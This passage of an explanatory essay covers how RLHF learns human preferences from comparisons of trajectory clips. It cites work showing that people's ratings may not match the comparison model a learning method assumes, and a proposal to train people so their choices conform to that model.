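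More varied comparisons would help. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that if people choose by reward plus future value, a learner that assumes this can recover their ends whatever they believe about the environment. An example suggests how. One clip shows two steps at the means and then the end, and another shows the common state, the means and then the end. Both clips finish in the same state, so whatever value the person puts on that state cancels. The rewards before it total −2 in the first clip and −1 in the second, and the difference reveals that a step at the means is worse than a step in the common state. Similarly, Alice's assistant could ask her whether she would choose ice cream or vegetables if both would leave her equally healthy.

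Learning from people's judgments still requires knowing which comparison they are making. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues in which people who trained an agent with rewards often rated how good each action was compared with the best one, whereas the learning method treated their ratings as immediate rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) proposes training people, and redesigning the interface in which they compare clips, so that their choices conform to the model that the learning method assumes. To the extent that this works, two people with the same ends and beliefs will choose differently between the same clips if they have learned different rules for comparing them.
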